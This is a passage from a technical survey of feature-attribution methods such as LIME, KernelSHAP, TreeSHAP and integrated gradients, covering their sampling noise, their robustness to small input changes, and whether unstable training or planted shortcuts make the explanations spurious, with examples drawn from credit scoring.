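The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. *Complete* means that the contributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output on the baseline data. *Linear* here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and marginal Shapley values satisfy both conditions. Conditional Shapley values violate linearity when features are correlated, as when they give $b$ credit in $f = a$. The baseline data must also include some values outside the neighbourhood, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine either behaviour near the row with piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks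 of moderate size are rich enough. Linear models are not, and most attribution methods describe them correctly. Tree ensembles produce steps instead of slopes, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover them, but a step up or down just beyond $x = 1$ gives the same one-feature counterexample. The theorem doesn't require correlated features, so it is separate from the impossibility result for collinear features.

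This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but attributions may still be better than guesses for the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also give two pieces of evidence about typical models. First, they prove that for functions of the form $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, and under a condition on the baseline, the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope at $x = 1$ with a probability between 25% and 50%.

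They also ran experiments on five small tables, including one of credit approvals, and trained ten neural networks with different seeds on each. For changes within 10% of a feature's range, they tested whether attributions could show if raising the feature would raise the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables and no better on others. These tasks concern small changes around the row, which suits methods that measure slopes. The experiments did not include tree ensembles.

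For questions like these, the alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to ask the model directly, by changing the feature and recording the output. If the output changes no faster than a known rate $L$, and the question is whether it changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves by up to $\delta$, then $n$ random queries never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

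$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{n}.$$

For a single feature, with $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries give a probability of 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000. The one-feature question is even easier for tree ensembles because, with the other features fixed, the output can change only at the thresholds where the trees split on that feature. One query in each interval between neighbouring thresholds, and one beyond each end, therefore gives the complete response.

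## Explanations that vary while the model stays fixed

Because LIME and KernelSHAP sample at random, the reasons a lender gives a refused applicant can depend on which run it used. Two applicants with almost identical files can also receive different reasons, even from a deterministic explainer. Researchers know what causes the variation between runs and have found ways to reduce it. Variation between similar inputs is harder to judge, because the model may really treat those inputs differently.

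### How sampling produces noise

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run drew 1,000 artificial rows and kept the five features that seemed most important. Only three features appeared in every run, and their order varied. The explanations vary because the artificial rows differ from run to run. Keeping a fixed number of features makes this worse, since a tiny change in the estimates can decide which feature takes the last place.

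Larger samples help, but slowly, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Suppose two features contribute 0.050 and 0.045, and the explainer estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.005. It will put them in the wrong order 24% of the time. Using four times as many samples halves the standard deviation and reduces this to 8%, and using sixteen times as many reduces it to 0.2%. If the two contributions are exactly equal, their estimated order will be random at any sample size.

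The amount of noise also depends on the data. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) created a table with eight features and split it into six regions, with three features determining the label inside each region. They trained a random forest on it and ran LIME 100 times on one row from each region. Different runs selected different features. In some regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separate the regions and missed the ones that determine the label inside them. For one row, sampling from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide recovered the local features.

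Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Over 50 runs, LIME consistently selected the same five features, including race and age. Zhang and colleagues considered these explanations trustworthy partly because they varied so little. That conclusion calls for caution, because their synthetic data show that LIME can also repeatedly select features that matter little near the row being explained.

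### Reducing noise in LIME

S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, chooses the sample size automatically. LIME often selects features one at a time, each time taking the feature that correlates most strongly with whatever the features already selected leave unexplained. S-LIME checks whether the leading candidate would probably win again with fresh samples. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the estimated correlations of the top two candidates, $n$ the number of samples, and $\hat\sigma^2$ the variance of the difference between the two candidates' terms for a single sample. S-LIME accepts the leader if

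$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2> z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. The factor of 2 is there because both the current run and the imagined repeat contain random error. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples would make a gap of that size significant and starts again. For example, if the gap reaches only 0.8 where 1.645 is necessary, S-LIME replaces 1,000 samples with $1{,}000\times(1.645/0.8)^2$, or about 4,200.

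The user has to set a maximum number of samples, because two equally important features would otherwise keep S-LIME running for a very long time. The confidence level applies to each choice of feature, not to the whole list. If five choices each just pass at 95% and are independent, the chance that all five recur is about 77%.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) attributes much of LIME's noise to how it weights its samples. The paper studies images, which LIME divides into segments. To make a sample, LIME switches each segment on or off with equal probability. It then gives a sample with $k$ segments off the weight $e^{-k/\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. With 20 segments and the default width of 0.25, the weight is about $10^{-7}$ for a sample with one segment off and about $10^{-70}$ for a sample with ten off. Only about 2 samples in 100,000 have fewer than two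 segments off, so most runs contain almost no usable information, and LIME's penalty on large coefficients pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

GLIME builds the weights into the sampling. In its binomial version, each segment stays on with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$ and every sample counts equally. With unlimited samples, it would give the same explanation as LIME. Tan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of samples each method needs. The bound for LIME is exponentially larger, though LIME may need fewer samples than that. In their experiments on 100 images, the top 20 segments from different LIME runs had an overlap of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400.

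Some of this stability may arise only because the samples are nearly identical. According to the formula, at a width of 0.25 the binomial version switches off a given segment with a probability of about one in nine million. A set of 400 samples would almost never include an altered image, and a linear fit to 400 copies of the same image gives the same coefficients every time, regardless of how much each segment matters. Another version of GLIME, which adds Gaussian noise directly to the input, was also stable and doesn't have this problem. With a width of 5 and 40 segments, typical weights are around 0.45, and LIME's weighting does little harm. Whether the diagnosis applies to a particular table therefore depends on the width and the number of features.

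### Reducing noise in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP's noise comes from sampling both background rows and feature subsets. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) addresses the noise from sampling subsets, which it groups into layers. Layer 1 contains the subsets with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on.

For a table with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 subsets, KernelSHAP uses all 30 subsets in layer 1 and all 210 in layer 2. It then draws the other 960 at random from the 32,526 subsets in layers 3 to 7, so two runs share few of these draws. ST-SHAP also uses all 910 subsets in layer 3, so it draws only the last 50 at random, all from layer 4. With a budget of exactly 30, 240 or 1,150, ST-SHAP draws no subsets at random.

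Kelodjou and colleagues measured stability on eight tabular datasets by explaining each row 20 times and dividing the number of features that appeared in all 20 explanations by the number that appeared in any. For one row of a dry bean dataset, KernelSHAP scored 0.74 with a budget of 200. ST-SHAP scored 1 whenever the budget filled complete layers, which its design guarantees.

Attributions can be repeatable and still be wrong. If ST-SHAP uses only layer 1, it averages a feature's effect when added first and its effect when added last, then adjusts all features equally to make the total correct. This ignores the feature's effect at every position in between. Kelodjou and colleagues compared the result with exact Shapley values for ten rows of credit card data. The average $R^2$ was 0.94 for a support vector machine and 0.81 for a neural network, but only 0.02 for a random forest, which is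 hardly better than giving every feature the same value. For the random forest, ST-SHAP had replaced random error with a fixed error that rerunning it would not reveal.

### Explanation multiplicity in SHAP

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much these sources of noise matter at ordinary settings. They used four tables and five types of model, from decision trees to the FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. To measure explainer noise, they kept the trained model fixed and varied the seed that draws the explainer's background rows. They explained each test row five times, each time with 100 new background rows, which gives ten pairs of explanations per row. They also varied the training seed with the explainer's settings fixed. This generally caused more disagreement than varying the explainer seed on the two small tables and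 less on the two large ones.

Researchers need a reference point to decide how much disagreement is a lot, so Hwang and colleagues compared the results with random baselines. For magnitudes, they imagined two explanations that each distribute a total of $T = 0.4$ at random among $d$ features, with feature $j$ receiving an average share $s_j$. The expected squared distance between the two is

$$\mathbb E\,\lVert X-Y\rVert^2=\frac{2T^2}{1+\kappa}\Bigl(1-\sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j^2\Bigr),$$

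where a larger $\kappa$ makes the two more alike. They tried several values of $\kappa$, gave roughly the top third of the features 60% to 80% of the total on average, and used the lowest resulting distance as the threshold. For rankings, they started from one order of the features and created random variations of it, with large departures less likely than small ones. They again used the lowest average disagreement as the threshold.

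The distance between explanations exceeded its threshold in about 0% of pairs for every dataset and model. The top three features were much less stable. The table gives results for KernelSHAP and the FT-Transformer with random background rows.

| Table | Rows | Features | Pairs with different top three | Pairs with different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
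| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the top feature changed across the five runs for 68% of applicants. On the fourth table, which concerns income, the top three features differed in 24% of pairs.

Magnitudes can look stable while the reasons change because many contributions are close together. If the contributions of 0.050 and 0.045 in the earlier example swap, the explanation moves by a distance of only 0.007, but the lender now names a different main reason. The magnitude threshold is also looser than the ranking threshold. For ten features, the formula gives a lowest magnitude threshold of about 0.125, which is 18 times the distance caused by that swap, while replacing a single feature in the top three is enough to exceed the ranking threshold. The contrast between 0% and 49% therefore reflects the thresholds as much as the explanations. The raw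 frequencies in the table are better evidence because they don't depend on a baseline.

Hwang and colleagues open with a German Credit applicant to whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk. No two of the five explanations had the same top three features, and one feature, the number of existing credits, ranked anywhere from second to eleventh. This applicant is far from typical. For the median applicant in that dataset, three features appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs. Still, a confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones with several types of model.

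More background rows reduce the noise. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top three features fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes table, disagreement fell to about zero when KernelSHAP used all the training rows, since its budget covered all 256 feature subsets. On German Credit, 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks still had different top three features when KernelSHAP used all the training rows, because it sampled only about 1,000 of the 65,536 subsets.

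Another way to reduce noise is to summarise the background as 100 representative points with K-means clustering. Repeated runs then agree much better with each other, but they may differ from the explanation based on all training rows. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of K-means explanations had different top three features from that explanation, compared with 6% of explanations based on random rows.

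These results don't apply to TreeSHAP, which has no explainer noise when the background is fixed. For models other than tree ensembles, reducing the noise often takes a manageable amount of computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one GPU to explain predictions for 9,000 applicants, or roughly ten seconds each. With 16 times as many background rows, explaining one refusal would take a few minutes.

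Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, found SHAP much more stable. They ran each explainer 50 times on 50 rows from each of four tables. They counted a ranking as reliable down to the point where the distributions of attributions for neighbouring features were no longer clearly separate. On two tables, SHAP's values were practically identical in every run. For a random forest, the reliable part of SHAP's ranking was at least as long as LIME's on 74% to 100% of rows, depending on the table. SHAP's values can be identical only if the background rows stay the same between runs, whereas Hwang and colleagues deliberately redrew them.

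### Small changes to the input

Once an explainer gives the same answer for the same row, it makes sense to ask how the answer changes for a slightly different row. Yeh and colleagues, who defined infidelity, also defined *max-sensitivity*, the largest change in the attribution $\phi$ within a distance $r$ of the row $x$:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\phi,x,r)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert.$$

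A lower value means greater input robustness. A similar measure, the local Lipschitz constant, divides each change in the attribution by the distance between the two rows. Noise in the explainer can inflate this ratio and make it useless. If rerunning the explainer changes the attribution by 0.01, the ratio is 10 for two rows 0.001 apart and 100 for two rows 0.0001 apart, even if the model behaves identically at both rows. Kelodjou and colleagues therefore call stability between runs a necessary condition for robustness.

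A smooth model limits how fast some attributions can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. For marginal Shapley values with a fixed background, moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes each $v(S)$ by at most $L\lVert x'-x\rVert$. A feature's contribution is an average of differences between two such values, so

$$|\phi_i(x')-\phi_i(x)|\le 2L\lVert x'-x\rVert.$$

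Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, proved bounds of this kind for methods that explain a prediction by removing features. The bounds are useless for tree ensembles, because their output jumps at thresholds and so has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. They also don't carry over directly to conditional Shapley values, because changing the kept features also changes the distribution of the removed ones.

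Random noise may produce unrealistic rows, so Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, compared each row with nearby counterfactuals instead. They trained logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron, and single, bagged and boosted decision trees on four tables common in fairness research. For each row, they ran the counterfactual search tool DiCE with several seeds, pooled the results and kept the nearest distinct ones. They computed SHAP values for the log-odds, using the same background data throughout, and measured how much each feature's SHAP value changed between the row and its counterfactuals. They also compared the stability of explanations between groups of people. They describe SHAP explanations as fragile because small, realistic changes to the input can shift attributions substantially.

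A counterfactual is by definition a row for which the model decides differently. SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and a fixed average, so their changes must add up to the change in the output. If the log-odds of default fall from 0.5 to −0.2, the contributions must fall by 0.7 in total, however good the explainer is. Käsbohrer and colleagues report each row's distance from the decision boundary, which helps readers interpret the shifts. A comparison with equally distant rows that receive the same decision would help show how much of the shift comes from crossing the boundary.

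### Whether a good explanation has to be robust

There is a reasonable argument for requiring explanations to be robust. Two applicants with nearly identical files and the same decision would expect similar reasons. If a ten-dollar difference in income reverses the order of those reasons, neither applicant learns much about what to change.

But robustness alone is easy to achieve. A lender could tell every applicant that income was too low. This explanation has a max-sensitivity of zero but contains no information about the model. It would score poorly on infidelity, which is one reason to measure both.

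Some faithful explanations also cannot be robust. Suppose a model uses only income and predicts a 30% risk of default below 30,000 dollars and 10% from there up, with half of all applicants on each side. The average prediction is 20%. An applicant who earns 29,995 dollars has an income contribution of +10 percentage points, and one who earns 30,005 has −10. Any explainer that gave both applicants similar numbers would misreport the model for at least one of them. The same holds for every method whose contributions add up to the difference from a fixed average. If the output changes by $\Delta f$ between two rows, then with $d$ features the attribution has to move by at least

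$$\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert\ge\frac{|\Delta f|}{\sqrt d}.$$

Such a method can therefore have a low max-sensitivity only where the model's output changes little. If a credit model has a sharp threshold that makes no economic sense, the lender should fix the model. An explainer that smoothed over the threshold would hide the problem.

Many robustness tests nevertheless ignore whether the prediction changed. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, criticise this practice and compare explanations only if the model predicts the same class before and after the change. In their tests on about 70,000 images, up to 99% of the pairs would have involved a changed prediction without this rule. Their changes, such as rotating an image 15 degrees, were much larger than a ten-dollar raise, so the share would probably be lower in most tests on tables. They also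 warn that a perfectly stable method can keep pointing to irrelevant features.

Requiring the same class is still too weak for credit decisions. If a lender refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 30%, two applicants with risks of 12% and 28% both get a loan, although the sums of their feature contributions must differ by 16 percentage points. Requiring nearly the same output is better, but still not enough. Let the output be the larger of $a$ and $b$, and compare the row $a = 1$, $b = 0.99$ with the row $a = 0.99$, $b = 1$. The output is 1 for both. The input gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and both gradients are correct, because only the larger feature affects the output. The Shapley values for a baseline of zero change only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). Conti and colleagues explain that some metrics divide the change in the explanation by the change in the output.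 Here the output doesn't change, so such a metric would severely penalise two correct explanations.

The model is the same in both calculations, yet one method looks fragile and the other robust. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, argue that claims about the stability of explanations are scientifically invalid unless researchers check them with more than one attribution method. The example supports a version of this claim, that a result for gradients shouldn't count as a finding about the model's explanations in general. But agreement between several methods wouldn't show that any of them is faithful.

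A test that distinguishes a fragile explainer from a sensitive model has to keep the trained model, background rows, explainer settings and output scale fixed. It also has to remove the explainer's randomness or measure it by rerunning the explainer on the unchanged row. It should report how much the model's output changed, and compare the shift in the explanation with the shift in the exact values of the same quantity between the two rows. TreeSHAP can compute these exact values for a boosted tree ensemble. If an applicant's KernelSHAP value for income changes by 0.08 after a small raise, and the TreeSHAP value with the same background rows changes by 0.07, the model accounts for nearly all of the change. If the TreeSHAP value doesn't change, the shift comes from the explainer.

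## The argument that unstable training produces spurious explanations

Even an exact explainer such as TreeSHAP can't show whether a model's responses are justified. According to the argument that unstable training produces spurious explanations, some of those responses are due to chance in the training run. But "unstable" and "spurious" each have several meanings, and the argument is sound for only some of them.

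### What "unstable" and "spurious" can mean

A trained model can depend on the random seed, as a multilayer perceptron does, or on small changes in the data, such as the removal of a few rows. It can be sensitive to one and not the other. Logistic regression, for example, barely depends on the seed, but its coefficients for collinear features can change a lot when a few rows change, and retraining with only new seeds would miss this.

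In this argument, *unstable training* has to mean that the resulting function changes materially with the seed or with small changes in the data. Engineers also use the term for a single run in which the optimiser takes large, noisy steps, but such runs may still end at similar functions.

An explanation can be spurious because of the explainer, the training run or the data, and each problem needs a different check.

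| Problem | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer misreports the model | LIME credits a column that the model ignores | Change the column and see whether the output changes |
| The explainer correctly reports a spurious sensitivity | One training run lowers an applicant's risk for high card balances, and the next run raises it | Retrain with new seeds and resampled rows |
| The explainer correctly reports a shortcut | The model relies on the number of calls from the collections department | Test the model on data without the correlation |

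In the last example, the lender's staff call borrowers who have already fallen behind. The column predicts default very well in old records but is empty for every new applicant. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a real case in which a model for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous.

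Researchers often use terms for the quality of explanations inconsistently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that one work may call a property robustness while another calls it stability or even fidelity. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) questions whether explanations are faithful because two equally accurate models can give different ones for the same prediction. But each explanation can be perfectly faithful to its own model, so the disagreement is at most evidence that a model has a spurious sensitivity, not that the explainer is faulty.

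### The argument and a worked example

The argument has three premises:

1. Unstable training yields different functions from the same, or nearly the same, data.
2. These functions differ mainly in sensitivities that the data do not determine.
3. Faithful attributions report these sensitivities.

The explanation of a single run therefore partly reflects accidents of that run. A stronger claim is that instability also makes the accidental sensitivities larger, so less stable training produces explanations with more spurious content.

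The closest published version of this argument is in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, by Brunet, Anderson and Zemel. They point out that most explanation methods take a single fixed model as given, although many models may solve the same problem almost equally well. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) examines business research, where people use SHAP and similar tools to learn about customers or markets. It concludes that an explanation of one model reflects only one of many admissible accounts of the data, and cites a proof that some ambiguity of this kind is inevitable with finite data.

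Two collinear features are enough to show how the argument works. Let $a$ and $b$ again have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of $\rho = 0.95$, and let the outcome be $0.5a + 0.5b$ plus noise. If a linear model's weights are off by $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$, its mean squared error rises by

$$\delta_a^2+\delta_b^2+2\rho\,\delta_a\delta_b=\frac{1+\rho}{2}(\delta_a+\delta_b)^2+\frac{1-\rho}{2}(\delta_a-\delta_b)^2.$$

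The right-hand side separates errors in the sum of the two weights from errors in their difference. With a correlation of 0.95, the factor is 0.975 for the sum and 0.025 for the difference. Raising both weights by 0.6 adds 1.404 to the error. Raising one by 0.6 and lowering the other by 0.6 adds only 0.036, because $a$ and $b$ are nearly equal in most rows and the two mistakes cancel. The table shows the attributions for the row $a = b = 1$.

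| Weights on $a$ and $b$ | Added error | Prediction | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (true) | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1.1, −0.1 | 0.036 | 1 | 1.1, −0.1 | 0.53, 0.47 |
| −0.1, 1.1 | 0.036 | 1 | −0.1, 1.1 | 0.47, 0.53 |

If the output is a risk score, an applicant refused by the model with weights 1.1 and −0.1 would learn that $a$ was the whole reason and that $b$ counted slightly in her favour. With the weights reversed, her score would be the same, but the roles of $a$ and $b$ would be swapped. Both sets of marginal values are exact, but neither matches the process that generated the data, in which $a$ and $b$ matter equally.

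The two inaccurate models have the same expected error, so accuracy can't determine which to use, even with an unlimited test set from the same population. A large enough test set could distinguish either model from the true weights. With 300 rows and a noise variance of 1, however, the expected gap in error is only about 1.6 standard errors.

### How far the premises hold

The example shows what near-equal accuracy permits, which is not the same as what training produces. Suppose someone fits the weights by ordinary least squares on $n$ rows with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The seed then makes no difference, but a fresh sample of rows does. The standard deviation of the weight on $a$ across samples is roughly

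$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n\,(1-\rho^2)}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and 30 rows, this is about 0.6, so weights like 1.1 and −0.1 would not be unusual. With 3,000 rows it is about 0.06, and such weights would almost never occur. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that found a more general tendency for explanations from equally accurate models to agree better as the training data grow. It adds that researchers still understand too little about how random factors in training affect this agreement. The first premise therefore has to be checked for each table and training procedure.

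More rows help less when the procedure makes an arbitrary choice between collinear features. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are nearly collinear, so the usual practice is to cluster them and use one variant from each cluster. The researchers picked each cluster's variant at random for each model. The models were about equally accurate on test data from the same mostly British population as the training data, but their accuracy varied much more on people from other populations. Accuracy in one group hardly predicted accuracy in the other (a rank correlation of 0.135). The study did not concern attributions, but a faithful explanation of one model would credit variants that another model doesn't contain.

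The second premise is a mathematical fact for the two-feature model. An added error of 0.036 allows the difference between the weights to be off by 1.2 but their sum by only 0.19. The same thing happens whenever the data determine a combination of quantities but not the individual quantities. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. A $\beta$ of 0.3 with a $D$ of 10 and a $\beta$ of 0.4 with a $D$ of 5 both give a rate of 0.2 per day, so both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. Yet infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and 15% in the second. In the researchers' own simulations, some models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

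There is no equally simple formula for neural networks, but D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified kind with one hidden layer, whose weights stay at their random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights. As the network and the dataset grow, any two random draws of the hidden weights lead to the same error on ordinary test data, but the two trained functions differ almost as much as that error allows. For any one network, the researchers could find a small shift of the inputs that tripled its error but barely affected a network with different random weights. This sensitivity is clearly spurious. However, they chose the shift with full knowledge of the network's weights, so the result doesn't show that ordinary rows would trigger the same response.

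The "mainly" in the second premise holds only if the models are equally accurate. If some runs end early or get stuck, their models may also differ in sensitivities that the data clearly determine. Those models are less accurate, which a test set can reveal.

The third premise holds for the marginal Shapley values in the example but barely holds for the conditional ones. The two features' marginal values differ by 1.2, while their conditional values differ by only 0.06, because the conditional calculation multiplies the difference by $1-\rho$.

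Even with marginal Shapley values, a feature can have a value of 0 and still strongly affect the output. In one example from work on clinical trials, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues, who cite this example, prove that the inference isn't valid in general. An explanation can therefore look sensible even when training has made the model sensitive to a feature by accident.

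The stronger claim, that instability makes spurious sensitivities larger, needs a further assumption. For a weight $w$ that varies between runs,

$$\mathbb E[w^2]=(\mathbb E[w])^2+\mathrm{Var}(w).$$

If the average weight stays the same, more variation means a larger typical size. Suppose half of all runs give $b$ a weight of 1.1 and the other half −0.1. The average is 0.5, but the root-mean-square weight is 0.78. However, the three premises don't imply that the average stays the same. A change in the training procedure can shrink all the weights while making them vary more relative to their size. Experiments are needed to determine whether larger steps or weaker penalties make neural networks more sensitive to unsupported features.

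### Stable shortcuts and unstable real signals

A model trained on the column of collection calls will rely on it in every run, because no other column predicts default as well. Its explanations will be stable across seeds and samples of rows but useless for new applicants. D'Amour and colleagues likewise argue that two identically trained models should share failures that come from the structure of the data. They also found that models differing only in their seed can learn different shortcuts, so retraining will expose some shortcuts but not those that every run learns.

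Runs can also agree because the training method always favors the same kind of model. Suppose the true weights in the example are changed to 0.8 and 0.2, and training adds a penalty of 0.2 times the sum of the squared weights. With unlimited data, every run then fits weights of about 0.51 and 0.39. The error rises by only 0.014, but the explanation makes the first feature look about 1.3 times as important as the second, when it is four times as important. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, warn that such a penalty may select a model that the observations don't identify. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) addresses this by training models to differ from one another, which uncovers features that ordinary training misses. The number of distinct models that fit the data then measures how far the data are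 from determining a single answer, and it is a much stronger test than a few reruns with new seeds.

The opposite case is a model whose explanations change although nothing in them is spurious. Suppose two credit bureaus each report an applicant's total debt, with small independent errors. One training run uses the first bureau's column, and the next run uses the second's. The main reason for a refusal changes from one column to the other, but both contain real information about debt, and both would still predict default among new applicants. Either explanation would correctly tell a refused applicant that her debts were too high.

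Retraining stability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to be free of spurious content. The weight of −0.1 in the two-feature example is spurious because the true effect of $b$ is positive, which enough data would reveal. Another run would give a different weight, which is a reason to suspect that the weight is spurious but doesn't prove it.

### Experiments with planted shortcuts

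Researchers can test explanations against a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data, but few have done so with tables. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) provides a way to generate synthetic tables for such tests, including tables with correlated and redundant columns.

Alshanti, in *Reliability-Oriented Evaluation of Explanation Signals under Real and Synthetic Stress Tests*, planted a misleading column in a synthetic dataset of 2,500 rows and 19 features. The column correlated with the label during training, and a later test reversed that correlation. He trained logistic regressions and random forests on repeated random splits of the data and compared how they ranked the features by global importance. The table below compares the results with those for a similar synthetic dataset without the planted column. Rank stability is the average rank correlation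 with the first run, and accuracy is the ROC-AUC.

| Table and model | Rank stability | Accuracy | Average change in prediction under the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut, logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| No shortcut, random forest | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Planted shortcut, logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Planted shortcut, random forest | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

The large changes in the predictions suggest that both models relied on the planted column. Yet their feature rankings were about as stable as without it, or more stable, and the logistic regression and the random forest shared the same five most important features. An auditor who checked only accuracy and stability would have seen nothing wrong. These results are consistent with a shortcut that every run learns. However, the evidence comes from one pair of synthetic tables that may differ in other ways,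 and it covers only global importance, not explanations of single predictions.

Alshanti also built harder versions in which the planted column was useful mainly in combination with other features. The overlap between the two models' top five features fell to 0.57 in a mild version and 0.27 in a strong one. In the strong version, though, the logistic regression's accuracy was 0.54, barely better than chance, so much of the disagreement may come from models that had learned very little.

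Most of the older evidence comes from images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a network to rely on the backgrounds of animal photographs. Attribution maps picked out the background well, scoring between 0.78 and 0.98 for similarity to one version of the correct answer. The researchers already knew to look at the background, but people who used the maps to judge the model did not convincingly reject it.

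In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then asked what happens when nobody knows about the shortcut. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class, and as normal if adding it switched less than 10%. The table gives the results for the tag as ranges over four gradient-based methods, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. A similarity of 1 means that two maps are identical.

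| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. With plain gradients on the dog photographs, the normal network's maps were closer to the tag (0.76) than those of the network that used it (0.71). All the methods did poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background.

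The comparison on untagged images simulates an auditor who has no example of the shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert her to it. The scores are hard to interpret on their own, because several show only weak similarity between the two networks' maps. To know whether 0.37 is a warning sign, the auditor would need the score for two normal networks trained with different seeds. If that is also about 0.37, she could not use the score to tell the shortcut's effect from ordinary variation between training runs.

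The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants did not clearly reject the faulty network, whichever explanation method they used. With a warning, only those who used a method for testing named concepts rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3 with or without the warning.

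Later papers disagree about how general these failures are. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explainers of every type on unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may be effective. *Feature salience* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that visual prominence affects attributions more than usefulness for the task does. It revisits a well-known case in which an attribution map highlighted a photographer's watermark that appeared only in the horse pictures. Many people took this as proof that such maps reveal what a model has learned, but the paper argues that a highlighted watermark is not in itself evidence of a shortcut.

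Some of these problems are smaller for tables. An exact marginal Shapley value is 0 for any column that the model ignores, so it can't cause the false alarm that Adebayo and colleagues saw with the tag. A conditional Shapley value can be nonzero for such a column, as when $b$ received 0.475 from a model that used only $a$. Columns also have names, so someone who knows the business may recognise a count of collection calls as a leak.

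A column's effect can still be hard to detect from unmarked cases. Suppose a yes-or-no column marks 5% of the training rows, and the model adds 2 to the log-odds when the answer is yes. The column's marginal Shapley value is 1.9 for marked rows but only −0.1 for the others. An auditor who reads the explanations of a few dozen ordinary applicants may not notice the column's effect.

### Whether an explanation should describe more than the deployed model

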